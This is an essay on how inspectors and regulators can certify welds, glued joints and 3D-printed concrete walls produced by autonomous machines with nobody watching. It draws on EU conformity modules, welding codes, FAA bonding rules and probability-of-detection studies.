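# Certifying Physical Artifacts Built by Autonomous Systems When Nobody Watched the Process

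## What certification is and what counts as unwatched production

Certification is an independent party's attestation that an object meets a set of written requirements. Inspectors certify welds, buildings, aircraft parts and many other things. They examine the finished object and how it was made, including who did the work, with what materials and at what settings. Machines now do some production work for hours with nobody watching. An inspector who arrives afterwards can still examine the object but may have little or no evidence of how it was made. People in some trades, especially welding, have long asked how much assurance is possible in that situation, but hardly anyone has written about it for robots and AI.

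In 2024 the German construction company Züblin said it had built the world's first load-bearing 3D-printed concrete walls, for a warehouse in Stuttgart, as Fabris (2024) reported in *In a world first, load-bearing concrete walls built with a 3D printer*. A load-bearing wall holds up whatever is above it. A printer of this kind pumps wet concrete through a nozzle and lays it down layer by layer. Suppose such a machine prints a wall overnight on an empty site, and an inspector arrives at eight in the morning to find it standing. The difficulty is working out what the inspector can learn about the wall at that point.

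An inspector can check a lot on the morning after a concrete wall is printed, including its position, its thickness, whether it is vertical, and whether it has cracks or sagging layers. The inside is harder to check. Concrete is weak in tension, so a load-bearing wall needs steel bars in it to avoid structural failure, as Ingenia's *Can 3D-printed concrete set new standards in housebuilding?* explains. A magnetic instrument can locate bars near the surface, but it can't show whether the concrete closed properly around them. If the printer stalled for forty minutes overnight, the next layer landed on concrete that had already begun to stiffen, and the bond there may be weak even though it looks like every other joint. *Large-Scale 3D Wall Printing* (Sedghi, Rashidi and Hojati, 2024) compares printed walls to masonry, and the comparison is apt for an inspector because layers, like bricks, can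 separate at many joints. The concrete is also still gaining strength. Engineers usually state the strength of concrete at 28 days, and no instrument can measure on the first morning what the wall will have reached by then.

### Conformity, testing and safety

Nobody can pass or fail the wall without a specification to compare it with. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a framework for EU product law, defines a technical specification as a document that prescribes technical requirements for a product, process or service. For the wall, that would be the drawings, the required strength of the concrete, the position of the steel and the permitted deviations. Conformity is agreement between the object and its specification. Inspection means examining an object, or the work on it, and judging the findings against the requirements. The glossary of StandardsPortal,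 a reference site on standards, defines certification as attestation by a third party. It can apply to processes, systems and persons as well as products, so an independent body can certify a welder or a factory as well as a weld.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, gives the example of a buyer who needs an aircraft part to withstand at least 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, about 500 times atmospheric pressure. The buyer can't tell whether a part meets this requirement by looking at it. NIST also cites a 1996 international definition of conformity assessment, which covers any activity that determines "directly or indirectly" whether a product meets the requirements, so evidence about the factory can count as well as evidence about the part itself.

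Tests are the more direct route. Non-destructive testing looks for internal flaws without damaging the object, for example with ultrasound or X-rays, but the inspector has to infer the flaw from a signal. In destructive testing, a technician crushes a cylinder of concrete from the same batch, or a laboratory presses down on a whole printed wall until it cracks. This measures strength directly but leaves the specimen unusable. To apply the result to the wall on site, the inspector must believe that the wall and the broken specimen are alike. The usual reason for believing this is that the same process produced both, so even a test of the product can depend on evidence about the process.

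A proof test avoids this by loading the actual object to a set level and checking that it survives. If jacks push on the overnight wall with the force the specification requires and nothing moves, the wall withstood that force on that day. The test doesn't show how close the wall came to failing or whether it will still hold in twenty years.

A product can also conform to every legal requirement and still be unsafe, and EU law explicitly provides for this. Article R33 of the Decision, titled "Compliant products which present a risk to health and safety", obliges national authorities to require the company responsible to remove the risk, withdraw the product from the market or recall it. Another article requires authorities that restrict a non-compliant product to state whether the product failed the safety requirements or the technical standard behind it had shortcomings. The wall could be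 unsafe in the same way if the engineer underestimated the wind. The robot could follow the drawing to the millimetre and the inspector could correctly report conformity, but the wall would still blow over. Better evidence about what the robot did overnight would not prevent this, because the mistake was in the design.

### Four sources of evidence

Evidence that an object is sound can come from its design, its production, the finished object or its service record. Design evidence consists of calculations, drawings and tests on specimens of the same type. It can show that a wall built as drawn would carry the roof. For the printed wall, process evidence would include records of the mix, the pump pressure, the time between layers and the air temperature through the night. Inspection of the finished wall supplies the measurements and tests from the next morning. The service record is the history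 of use of this object or others like it.

These sources can replace one another only partly. Brick walls have been in service for centuries, but load-bearing printed walls have been in service for only about two and a half years, if Züblin's claim to be first is right, and the wall printed last night has no service history. The design file doesn't show whether the robot followed the design. On the first morning, the inspector therefore has to rely on process evidence and on examination of the wall. If the process evidence is missing, the examination must also establish what that evidence would have shown.

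### How EU law already lets makers choose

Since the 1990s, EU product law has allowed one source of evidence to be traded for another through a set of procedures for showing conformity, called "modules". The 2008 Decision contains the current set. It is a template and doesn't itself regulate any particular product. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes its contents as reference provisions for sectoral acts, the laws on particular classes of goods. Legislators pick the modules that suit the product and its risks. Most modules involve a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has put forward to the European Commission as competent.

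| Module | What the notified body examines | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| B, type examination | The technical design, through documents, specimens or both | Design |
| D, production quality assurance | The maker's quality system for production, final inspection and testing | Process |
| F, product verification | Every product, or a random sample from each lot | Finished product |
| G, unit verification | One individual product, with its technical documentation | Finished product and design |
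| H, full quality assurance | The maker's quality system for design, production, final inspection and testing | Design and process |

Module B certifies only that the design, or *type*, is acceptable, so the maker needs a further module to show that the items produced match that type. Modules D and F are two ways to do this. Under D, the notified body visits the premises, approves the quality system, audits it periodically and may make unannounced visits. It reviews inspection reports, calibration data and staff qualifications. It may test products during a visit, but it doesn't have to test each one. Under F, the notified body tests the products and doesn't approve any quality system.

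Module E is similar to Module D, but the maker's approved quality system covers only final inspection and testing. The system's documents describe the tests done after manufacture, while those under Module D also describe the manufacturing techniques and the tests done before and during production.

Where a law makes outside assessment mandatory, Article 4 requires legislators to consider the manufacturer's need to choose between quality assurance and product certification. If the sectoral law offers that choice, a manufacturer who would rather not open the factory to auditors can have the products tested instead.

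Even under F and G, the manufacturer must take "all measures necessary" so that the manufacturing process and its monitoring ensure conformity. The manufacturer can choose what the outside assessor examines, but it must still know its own production line. F also relies on process evidence if the manufacturer opts for sampling, because the products must then come in homogeneous lots, and the manufacturer must ensure that the process and its monitoring keep them homogeneous. Without that, forty good items from a lot are much weaker evidence about the forty-first.

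Module G is the closest match to a one-off wall because it covers a single object, and where no standard exists, the notified body decides which tests are appropriate. The match is only an analogy, because the Decision covers goods that companies place on the market, while a wall that a robot prints on site mostly falls under building codes. The Decision's preamble also lists construction products among the sectors that may need their own adaptations. The modules are useful here because they show legislators deciding, product by product, which mixtures of evidence can earn a certificate.

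The European Parliament and Council made conformity assessment the manufacturer's duty on the ground that the manufacturer has "detailed knowledge of the design and production process", an assumption that autonomous production strains. The Decision defines a manufacturer as a natural or legal person who makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. The company behind a robot can meet this definition, though the robot can't. The company stays responsible however little its staff saw, but it may no longer have the detailed knowledge. The European Commission (2026) planned to propose a revision of this framework in the third quarter of 2026, alongside changes to market surveillance and standardisation, under a single European Product Act.

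### Four meanings of "nobody watched"

People use the phrase "nobody watched" for at least four situations, and an inspector would want to know which one applies.

In the worst cases of unwatched production, no record of the process exists. For example, a printer builds a wall with no camera on site, and it either keeps no log or overwrites it. No one can later recover what happened, so the inspector has only the design and the wall.

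More often the maker has a record and nobody else does. The printer's controller wrote a log that looks fine, but one fault can spoil both the wall and the log. If the flow sensor reads too high, the machine pumps too little concrete and records the correct amount. Some logs contain only the controller's commands, with no measurement of what the nozzle did. The maker's own record still has value, and for some goods it is legally sufficient. Under Module A, the least demanding of the EU's conformity assessment modules, the manufacturer compiles the documentation and declares conformity on its sole responsibility, without an outside assessor.

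Production can also count as unwatched when a record exists, even one from an independent source, but nobody has reviewed it. The record might be eight hours of video and a few million sensor readings stored on a disk. This case is by far the easiest to fix because all the evidence exists, and someone can review it or write software to search it for pauses and pressure drops.

Finally, someone may have watched the whole process without understanding it. An engineer who stays all night might see the robot slow down at a corner and add water to the mix, but not know whether that was a sensible response to the cold or a mistake. Watching only helps a person who knows which settings produce sound walls. Industry gets that knowledge from process qualification, the trials and tests done before production to show that a defined process yields acceptable results. A machine that revises its own method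 during production can leave the range those trials covered. When people plan a change to the quality system, Module D requires the manufacturer to tell the notified body, which decides whether it needs to reassess. If a robot changes its procedure overnight, neither step can happen before the change takes effect.

Automation often leaves more evidence of the process than manual work does. A bricklayer leaves no record of how thick each bed of mortar was or how long each break lasted. A printer has to track the position and speed of its nozzle to work at all, so keeping that data takes almost no extra effort. But its log covers only the quantities someone fitted a sensor for, whereas a bricklayer can notice other problems. If the sand arrived damp and nobody thought to measure moisture, even a long and precise log won't show it.

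### Where unwatched production exists in 2026

The most visible cases are in construction. RIC Robotics, a Californian company, deployed two autonomous printing systems to print 65 of the 106 homes in Cleora, a development in Salida, Colorado (Quirke, 2026, *Robots build one of world's largest printed neighbourhoods*). The company also worked on Sacramento's first permitted printed home, which took 12 days to print (Quirke, 2026, *Concrete home printed in 12 days could set permitting precedent*). By late September, it and two partners had finished printing the first printed home approved by Los Angeles County (Quirke, 2026, *Los Angeles County approves first printed home*). A standard for printed walls now exists, though local authorities have been approving them case by case, according to the trade show CONEXPO-CON/AGG.

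The word "autonomous" somewhat overstates how little people are involved. *Cobod Introduces Multifunctional Robot for 3D Construction Printing* describes a large gantry printer that still needs "limited operators" and makes only part of the building. A Danish student village of 36 flats, which ArchDaily's *3D Printed Homes* covered in September 2026, combined printed structural elements with conventional construction and took 12 months. Most robots on building sites don't build walls. Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, writes that small machines doing repetitive tasks have had the most success for years, and that this is only beginning to change as money arrives, including SoftBank's backing for Gravis Robotics in a $200 million deal. In practice, a wall built overnight probably has a technician somewhere nearby and a log on the controller. An inspector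 is therefore more likely to face a record that only the maker holds, or that nobody has opened, than a missing one.

Factories have used unwatched production for longer. Machine shops run computer-controlled metal-cutting tools through unstaffed night shifts, a practice called lights-out manufacturing, although people still set up the tools, load the stock and measure the parts. In self-driving laboratories, software picks the next experiment and robots carry it out, while people supply the materials and fix jams. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, can work for hours between human instructions. They produce no physical object, so what inspectors know about walls and welds applies to them only by analogy. But they commonly leave a full transcript of the commands they ran, which their users often don't read.

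## Welds and glued joints: defects the finished product does not show

Engineers dealt with hidden production faults long before autonomous construction. A weld that looks perfect can be brittle, and a glued joint can have almost no strength without any visible flaw. A production step whose result can't be fully verified by later inspection is called a special process, and the usual remedy is to control the work while it happens.

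### Untestable, or just expensive to test

ISO 9001, the most widely used standard for quality management, covers such steps in clause 8.5.1(f). The 2015 edition requires a company to validate, or qualify, any process whose output it can't verify by later monitoring or measurement, and to revalidate it periodically. A new edition came out on 16 September 2026, according to Behaviour's *Training in 2027*. The final draft of that edition, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), includes a note on special processes, whose output "cannot be readily or economically validated". ISO's glossary has used those words for years. They are looser than the clause, because a process would count as special if validating its output were merely too expensive.

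Defects in finished joints can go undetected for different reasons. Only cost stops a pipeline company from X-raying every weld on a thousand-kilometre line. A laboratory can measure a weld's toughness very well, but only by cutting a bar out of it and breaking the bar with a swinging hammer, which destroys the weld. For some glued joints, no instrument in ordinary factory use can reliably distinguish a good joint from a bad one.

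How much cheaper inspection would help certify an unwatched machine's work depends on the defect. If inspection robots made X-rays nearly free, pipeline welds would no longer need special treatment for the flaws that X-rays show, and it would matter much less that nobody watched the welder. The robots wouldn't help with toughness, because a laboratory would still have to destroy the weld to measure it. Checking the glue would require someone to invent a better instrument.

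ISO's *Quality requirements for fusion welding of metallic materials* (2024) classes welding as special because "it is not always possible to verify the final result by testing". Tests can still establish many things about a weld, but ISO concludes that welding normally needs continuous control, specific procedures that welders follow, or both. This allows for welding that nobody watches continuously, as long as the procedure is sound and the welder follows it.

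### What an inspector can and can't see in a weld

An arc welder melts the edges of two pieces of steel together, usually with added filler metal, and the molten pool freezes within seconds. The steel beside the pool doesn't melt, but it gets hot enough for its crystal structure to change. If this heat-affected zone cools too fast, it turns hard and brittle, and trapped hydrogen can crack it. Preheating the plates slows the cooling.

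Heat input, the energy the arc delivers per millimetre of weld, also affects the cooling rate. It is roughly voltage times current divided by travel speed, so an arc running at 25 volts and 200 amperes and moving at 5 millimetres per second delivers 1,000 joules per millimetre. With too little heat the steel cools too quickly, and with too much its grains grow coarse and it loses toughness. The coating on some welding rods picks up moisture from the air, and that moisture supplies the hydrogen, so welders store those rods in heated ovens.

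Once the plates have cooled, their surface doesn't show whether anyone preheated them. An early inspection can also miss hydrogen cracks, which sometimes appear a day or two after the weld cools. For certain high-strength steels, the American welding code therefore requires inspectors to wait 48 hours.

Many weld defects are visible in the finished product. *Weld Inspection* (Miller, 2014) sorts defects by how an inspector can find them. An inspector can see that a weld is too small, too short or misaligned, and can also see undercut, a groove melted into the plate beside the weld and left unfilled. Ultrasound or X-rays are needed to find trapped slag and incomplete fusion, where the weld metal lies against the plate without joining it. Cracks and gas pores are visible if they reach the surface, but otherwise they also require ultrasound or X-rays. The list omits brittleness because it is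 a property of the metal, not a discontinuity in it.

Miller, a welding engineer at the equipment maker Lincoln Electric, had argued earlier that inspectors relied far too much on looking at finished welds. According to *Creating Quality with Visual Inspection* (Miller, 2001), good-looking welds are generally good, but the main exception is one low-heat form of gas-shielded welding, which can produce an excellent-looking weld without proper fusion underneath. The lecture also quotes A. M. Gresnigt of Delft University: "Most serious failures in performance are due to gross error". Gresnigt's examples are using the wrong filler and forgetting to preheat, neither of which is easy to spot afterwards.

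But one of Miller's own stories, though only an anecdote, suggests that some failures blamed on hidden defects happen because nobody did the easy inspection. At a meeting about fractured highway bridges, engineers discussed hydrogen cracking and fracture mechanics at length. Then a welder with no engineering training remarked that none of the failed welds in the photographs would have met the code's visual criteria, so an inspector with a flashlight could have rejected them all.

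### From trial weld to finished building

Welding rules are meant to compensate for what inspectors can't see by tying each production weld to a test weld that has been cut up. *Welding procedure*, from the British welding research organisation TWI, describes the usual route. The manufacturer drafts a preliminary welding procedure specification, which covers things like the material, welding method and machine settings. A competent welder follows it to make a test piece. Technicians examine the piece for flaws, then cut it into specimens for mechanical testing. The settings used and the test results go into a qualification record, and an independent examiner decides whether to approve it. The manufacturer uses the approved record to write the final specification that welders follow in production.

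European standards let some manufacturers skip the test and rely on documented experience with the same type of joint, within limits. AWS D1.1, the American code for structural steel welding, includes prequalified procedures that need no trial as long as the welder stays inside the stated bounds. The assurance for those procedures comes from many old test welds that other people made.

Welders need their own approval, because a good welding procedure doesn't help if the welder can't follow it. A welder makes a test piece under the conditions of the job, and a pass also covers joints that the standard considers easier. Under the European rules TWI describes, somebody has to confirm every six months that the welder has been doing that kind of work successfully. To keep the approval, the welder also either retakes the test every three years or has two recent welds tested every two years. A third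 option relies on the manufacturer's audited quality programme and its records of acceptable welds.

For automatic equipment, the European rules require the person who sets up or adjusts the machine to pass a qualification that includes a functional test suited to the welding unit. Someone who only loads and unloads a robot needs no approval. ASME, whose code covers boilers and pressure vessels, requires approval for operators of both mechanised and automatic equipment. Under both sets of rules, the examiner tests a person and assumes that the machine will do what that person set it to do.

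For American steel buildings, the inspection tasks during production are listed in Chapter N of AISC 360, the specification of the American Institute of Steel Construction. The model building code refers to this specification, so it usually binds the contractor. *Quality Planning for Steel Construction Inspection* (Gase, 2025) reviews the current version. Before welding, inspectors check the welders' qualification records, the welding procedure, the filler certificates, the grade of steel and the fit between the parts. They also check that there is a system for identifying who made each weld.

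According to Miller's 2014 lecture, the inspector checks machine settings, travel speed, gas flow, preheat and the temperature between passes against the procedure during welding. After welding, the inspector looks for cracks, poor fusion at the surface, undercut, porosity and the wrong size or profile.

Chapter N labels each inspection task *perform* or *observe*. An inspector does a perform task for every joint and an observe task at random, and Gase notes that work needn't wait for the random checks. Checking the finished weld is a perform task, but checking that the welder is following the procedure is only an observe task. Most welds in an ordinary steel building are therefore made with no inspector watching, which the code allows.

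A committee of the Structural Engineers Association of California objected to this and wanted inspectors to check the intermediate steps on every weld. In Modern Steel Construction (2010), four people involved with Chapter N explained why AISC had refused. They said full inspection would have massively increased the work and created a hold point at every step, where work stops until an inspector accepts it. They also thought that requiring an inspector to be present achieves little if nobody says what the inspector should do. They conceded that there "may be some merit" in the worry that inspectors could abuse the freedom that *observe* gives them.

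I-beams welded by a robot overnight could pass the inspection tasks before and after welding without much trouble. The observe tasks during welding are harder because they rely on random checks, which only work if an inspector might arrive at any moment, and no inspector visits an unstaffed site overnight. A log of current, voltage and temperature could arguably do better than occasional visits because it covers every weld, but it would miss rust on the joint or an unplugged rod oven.

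### Ultrasound, and how a good record reduces it

In the 2010 text, which Miller quotes, Chapter N also requires ultrasonic testing of groove welds that run through the full thickness of steel at least 8 millimetres thick, where the load puts the joint in tension. Inspectors test all of these welds in risk categories III and IV, which include buildings such as large schools and hospitals. They test 10 percent in category II, which covers most ordinary buildings.

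The one-in-ten ultrasound sample in Chapter N is intended to indicate whether welders were using appropriate procedures and practices. Inspectors use the tested welds to judge the process, then apply that judgement to the welds nobody tested. The sample is poor protection against a single bad weld, which has a 90 percent chance of not being tested.

The testing rate depends on each welder's record. Where the rate starts at 100 percent, it can drop to 25 percent for a welder with a reject rate of 5 percent or less over at least 40 welds, if the engineer and the building authority agree. Where it starts at 10 percent, it rises to 100 percent for a welder with more than 5 percent rejects after at least 20 tested welds. Applying Chapter N's rules therefore requires knowing who made each weld.

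Forty welds are a small sample. A welder who spoils 15 percent of welds still has about a 5 percent chance of showing two rejects or fewer in 40, which would earn the lower rate. That calculation also assumes that ultrasound catches every bad weld, which it doesn't. Even on bridges, FHWA (2024), the US highway agency, warned of increased uncertainty in the tests. The arrangement also assumes that the welder who makes the next four hundred welds is in some useful sense the same one who made the first forty.

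### Glued joints

Adhesive bonding is a harder case than welding. Aircraft makers like it because glue spreads the load over a wide area and needs no holes, which saves weight. To get a strong joint, the technician has to clean and prepare both surfaces so that the adhesive bonds to them chemically, then apply the right mixture and cure it properly. If someone leaves a trace of silicone on a surface, the glue can harden and fill the joint completely while hardly sticking to that surface. Engineers call this a weak bond, or a kissing bond in the extreme case where the surfaces touch but barely adhere.

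Ultrasound finds gaps because sound reflects strongly where a solid meets air. A kissing bond has no gap, so most of the sound passes through, much as it would in a good joint. *Structural Bonding* (2021), by the Transport Airplane Metallic and Composite Structures Working Group, concludes that practical inspection methods can't reliably detect weak bonds, in the factory or in service. The group, which included engineers from Airbus, Boeing, several airlines and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, also saw no way to manage large weak bonds by structural analysis. Its first line of defence is strict control of materials and process, and its second is a structure that holds even if some of the glue fails.

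Section 25.605 of the US airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes names gluing as an example of a process that may need close control, and when it does, the maker must follow an approved process specification. For small aeroplanes, section 23.573(a)(5) used to set out three options for joints whose failure could bring the aircraft down. The FAA has since replaced that rule with more general language, but its guidance on composite structures, *AC 20-107B* (2009), still lists the same three options.

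The maker can work out how large an area of failed glue the structure can have and still carry limit load, the highest load expected in service, and add design features that stop the failure from spreading beyond that area. Alternatively, the maker can proof test every critical joint on every aircraft to limit load, or use a repeatable and reliable inspection method that ensures the strength of each joint.

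CompositesWorld's *Certification of bonded composite primary structures* (c. 2014) reports the view of Boeing's Kay Blohowiak and colleagues that no inspection method had been shown to measure long-term bond strength, and that proof testing every joint would be prohibitively expensive. That left tolerant design, which usually means putting fasteners through the glued joint. Engineers call these fasteners "chicken rivets". The carbon-fibre structures of the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 still need thousands of mechanical fasteners.

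Thomas Kruse of Airbus said in the same article that even perfect control of the bonding process wouldn't satisfy the regulation without one of the other measures. So regulators don't accept process evidence as a full substitute for knowing the strength of the joint. When they can't know it, they ask for a structure that survives even if the joint is weaker than expected.

### What 73 failures show

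The best evidence on how glued joints fail in service comes from *Bond-Related Aircraft Accidents/Incidents* (Momm, Ilcewicz and colleagues, 2021), an FAA-sponsored review. The reviewers searched public accident databases and related documents for cases where a bond failure had contributed, and found 73, involving civil aircraft registered in 13 countries. They then sorted the cases by cause. Some cases had more than one cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

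| Cause of the bond failure | Share of the 73 events |
|---|---|
| Production | 52% |
| Maintenance | 36% |
| Design | 21% |
| Operation | 3% |
| Undetermined | 8% |

Production or maintenance played a part in 60 of the 73 events according to the analysis, or 59 according to the conclusions. In at least 42, investigators found signs that the bond had degraded from exposure to its environment or that the glue had come away from the surface.

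Some of these failures had mundane causes. In 1999, an airliner in Australia lost a protective strip from a propeller blade because adhesive tape used during a repair had left silicone in the joint. In another propeller case, the repairers had mixed the two parts of the glue in the wrong ratio. In the conference version of the review, Momm and colleagues describe a glider that lost part of its wing after 18 hours of flight. Its manufacturer had been training workers on the job, with few written instructions or acceptance criteria.

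Inspection did not prevent these failures. A helicopter returned to service with glued rotor bearings after 25 years in storage, and at least four repair stations inspected the bearings and judged them airworthy before one of them failed. In 2002, a Boeing 747 engine failed from a defect that its maker had found at the factory and accepted, an unbonded patch 12 millimetres across inside a fan blade. The patch grew to about 22 millimetres in service, and three kinds of required inspection, all intended to find other faults, missed the growth.

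Extra load paths didn't guarantee safety either. Aloha Airlines flight 243 lost about 5.5 metres of its upper fuselage in 1988, even though rivets as well as glue held the skin joints together. The glue had failed after poor surface preparation, fatigue cracks had grown in the joints, and the maintenance programme hadn't caught them.

Momm and colleagues conclude that no additional layer of protection, such as redundant load paths, advanced inspection or protection against moisture, can alone guarantee the joint if the maker hasn't adequately controlled the material and process. I think the evidence supports this, though I have some reservations about how far it goes.

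The review covers only failures, not joints from sloppy workshops that held, so an inspector can't use the 52 percent to estimate how likely an undocumented joint is to fail. The reviewers also note that some investigations were much more thorough than others. The review isn't independent of the official view, because Larry Ilcewicz, who co-wrote it, was the FAA's chief adviser on composites and also advised the 2021 working group. The aircraft were all certified, and many of the faulty joints came from approved factories or repair shops. Process evidence can also be complete when the process itself is wrong. In one 2004 engine case, two organisations had fitted panels by following the engine maker's own bad instructions.

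### Pulling on the glue with a laser

Laser bond inspection is the most direct attempt to detect kissing bonds, which ultrasound alone would miss. A technician fires a short, powerful laser pulse at the surface, which sends a compression wave through the joint. The wave reflects off the far side as tension and pulls on the glue from within. This acts as a small proof test. A sound bond survives, while a weak one breaks and ordinary ultrasound can then find the break.

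David Lahrman of LSP Technologies, which developed the equipment, told CompositesWorld that the company couldn't convert the laser's energy level into an absolute bond strength. Engineers would have to calibrate it by testing sample joints, some of them deliberately weak, and then pulling similar samples apart, so the result again depends on the samples resembling the product. The method also tests only individual points. Lahrman suggested one per square inch, which leaves the glue between them untested. A joint that passes may still degrade when moisture gets in. Even so, for an aircraft part that a robot glued overnight, a few hundred small proof tests would be far better evidence than an ultrasonic scan.

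### "You cannot inspect quality into a product"

People in manufacturing often quote this line as if it settled whether inspecting finished products can work. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician and management thinker, credited it to Harold Dodge, a pioneer of sampling inspection. In Deming's 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, as quoted in Miller's 2014 lecture, the passage continues, "The quality is there or it isn't by the time it's inspected."

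The argument is that inspection can't improve an object because the object's quality is already fixed when the inspector arrives and looking at it doesn't change it. Both premises are roughly right, though concrete keeps hardening and hydrogen cracks can form later.

Deming advised companies to improve production and stop relying on mass inspection, because they pay people to make the defects and inspectors don't find them all. This reasoning usually holds, but it depends on the costs and on the test. A company that found and threw away every bad part would still deliver only good ones, and Deming accepted that 100 percent inspection is sometimes necessary.

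This doesn't show that an inspector can't judge a single object. If the quality "is there or it isn't", the inspector has a fact to discover. The slogan justifies refusing to certify an object only if no available test can detect the property without destroying the object. That is true of toughness and, for most practical purposes, of weak bonds, but not of an undersized weld, which anyone can measure with a gauge, whoever or whatever made it. When ISO writes that weld quality is "manufactured into the product, not inspected", it blurs the claim that manufacturing determines quality with the claim that inspection can't detect it.

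An inspector who refuses to certify unwatched work therefore can't rely on citing Dodge alone, and has to name particular faults that the available tests would miss. For a steel frame, forgotten preheat would qualify, but a missing weld would not, because the tests would catch it.

### When the welder keeps changing

A weakness of process qualification is that it holds only while the process stays the same. Welding codes handle this through *essential variables*, the settings and conditions that can affect the quality or strength of the weld. TWI lists material type, welding process, thickness range and sometimes welding position among them. If a manufacturer changes one beyond what the standard allows, the procedure is no longer valid and needs a new approval test.

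A conventional robot that repeats a program fits this system well. An adaptive robot measures the joint as it welds and adjusts. Suppose it finds a wider gap than expected and slows from 5 millimetres per second to 4 to fill it. At the same voltage and current, the heat input rises from 1,000 to 1,250 joules per millimetre. If the procedure allows 25 percent more heat than the test weld received, the robot is exactly at the limit. If it slows any further, the weld falls outside the qualified procedure, even though the robot may have a good reason to slow down.

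The simplest fix is to qualify a range of settings and have a separate controller keep the robot within it. This works because the steel responds to the heat it receives, regardless of which software chose the setting. A manufacturer wouldn't need to understand the robot's reasoning, provided that independent sensors recorded what the arc did. But Miller's 2001 lecture warns that weld problems usually involve several variables at once and that people often overlook how they interact. Even within that range, a robot could combine the lowest permitted preheat with the lowest heat input on the thickest plate, producing a cooling rate that no test piece ever had.

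When a learned model decides how to handle gaps and corners, it does part of a skilled welder's job, so a software update looks more like a change of welder than a machine adjustment. By analogy with the rules for people, the software version would be an essential variable, and each update would require a new test piece. The ultrasonic testing record would also restart, with full testing until the new version had completed forty welds. TWI and AISC don't propose this; it extends rules written for people and for machines that people set up.

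Human welders also get tired, pick up bad habits and lose their eyesight, which is partly why the six-monthly confirmations exist. But they mostly change slowly and one at a time, whereas an update can alter a hundred robots on the same night. The manufacturer at least knows the date of the update, and testing one robot gives some evidence about the others, although cable wear and sensor calibration will differ between machines. If the update has a fault that the test piece doesn't reveal, all hundred robots will repeat it in their welds.

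The analogy gets weaker for an AI model that writes software or produces designs. Metallurgists know which welding variables matter from decades of breaking test pieces. Nobody has a comparable list of variables for a large AI model, where a new version, a reworded instruction or a different set of tools might each change the results. A company could treat all of them as essential variables and retest after every change, but it would have no equivalent of the 25 percent heat allowance for deciding which changes are harmless.

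Gluing robots are closer to that situation than welding robots. The 2021 working group wrote that engineers still lack a system-level understanding of how particular materials, adhesives and preparation steps combine, and that changing any of them can make bonds less reliable. Makers often need many trials to find conditions that work. A robot that improvised a new way of cleaning the surface might depart from those conditions without its sensors detecting a problem, and the joint could pass every ordinary inspection.

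## How much a passed inspection proves

A joint that passes inspection may still have a defect. The probability depends mainly on how often the inspection catches that kind of defect and how common the defect was before inspection. Researchers can measure the catch rate in advance on test pieces. How common the defect was depends on the process that made the joint, so an inspector who knows nothing about the process can't calculate this probability.

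### How likely an inspector is to find a flaw

Probability of detection is the chance that a given inspection finds a flaw of a given size. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* includes the condition "given their existence" in its definition. The figure therefore applies to parts that have flaws, and it doesn't give the chance that a passed part is sound.

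To measure how reliably an inspection finds cracks, researchers make test pieces with known cracks and have inspectors examine them alongside sound pieces without knowing which are which. They record each crack as found or missed, then fit a curve showing how the probability of detection changes with crack size. The curve normally rises from near zero for tiny cracks towards 100 percent for large ones.

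The curve comes from a limited number of trials, so aerospace engineers add a safety allowance by using the *90/95 flaw size*, which an inspection finds at least 90 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence. The quickest way to demonstrate it is to give an inspector 29 pieces with flaws of that size and require 29 hits. An inspector who finds only 90 percent of such flaws would find all 29 with probability 0.9^29, or about 0.047, just under the 5 percent that 95 percent confidence allows. With 28 pieces the probability would be 0.052, so 29 is the minimum. If the inspector misses one, the demonstration needs 45 hits out of 46.

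Good inspectors will often fail this test. Someone who finds 95 percent of flaws has only a 23 percent chance of finding all 29. The test must also include plenty of sound pieces, because otherwise an inspector who called every piece cracked would get a perfect score.

Flawed specimens are expensive, and NASA has published guidance for demonstrations that use fewer than 29. Inspecting one cracked piece 29 times can't replace inspecting 29 different ones, because repeated inspections of one crack provide no information about how detection varies between cracks, according to the handbook pages of AFGROW, a crack-growth analysis program.

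Spacecraft engineers assume that inspection missed a crack of the 90/95 size in the worst possible place, then calculate whether the part would survive. For common methods, NASA has standard flaw sizes that it expects most certified inspectors to find, so it doesn't require each inspector to demonstrate this. Many of these sizes are old, and Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* traces a set of them to flat aluminium panels from early in the Space Shuttle programme. It advises readers to treat them as plausible rather than definite. A welded corner in a robot-built steel frame differs from those panels in shape, material and surface, so the inspector would need new trials.

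### Blind trials of inspectors

Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, tested 30 trained bridge inspectors on a mock highway bridge at Purdue University. The steel hung about 25 feet up, so the inspectors worked from a lift, as they would on a real bridge. The painted part had 147 specimens with 70 cracks, between half an inch and 5⅜ inches long. The inspectors took just over four hours on average. Most had rarely seen a real fatigue crack, which is caused by repeated loading.

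The inspectors found 65 percent of the 70 cracks on average. The best found 60 and the worst found 22. Across all inspectors, a one-inch crack had a 50 percent chance of detection, and a crack had to be 5½ inches long to reach 90 percent. The results were too scattered to put a 95 percent confidence bound on that length, so the trial produced no 90/95 flaw size. Inspectors also reported an average of 90 cracks that weren't there, so only about a third of their calls were right.

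Crack length explained only part of this. Of the 30 inspectors, 23 found the smallest crack, which was at a rivet hole, but nobody found a 3¼-inch crack beside a weld. All 30 also missed two other cracks. If each inspector had an independent 35 percent chance of missing a crack, all 30 would miss a particular one about twice in 100 trillion trials. Those three cracks were evidently hard for everybody to find, so sending a second inspector would have done little good.

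Detection was much worse on unpainted weathering steel, where 11 inspectors found 11 percent of the cracks. That figure is probably too low, because rust had spread over the cracks, whereas traffic on a real bridge would have kept them fresh. From the ground, inspectors found 4 percent, though the girders hid some cracks completely. More experienced inspectors did slightly worse, if anything. Campbell and colleagues recommended requiring inspectors to pass a practical test, since training courses alone evidently didn't produce consistent results.

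These findings weren't a complete surprise. In a study published in 2001, FHWA had given state inspectors ten tasks at seven test bridges. Inspectors tended to notice widespread deterioration but were unlikely to find local defects such as cracks.

Instruments can reveal flaws that people can't see, but people still have to use them and interpret the signals. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, had several teams inspect the same nuclear welds under easier conditions than they would face in a power plant. The teams' performance still varied greatly, and none of the techniques could accurately measure the depth of a flaw. Performance also varied widely in further blind tests that the NRC and foreign partners ran on 14 test pieces.

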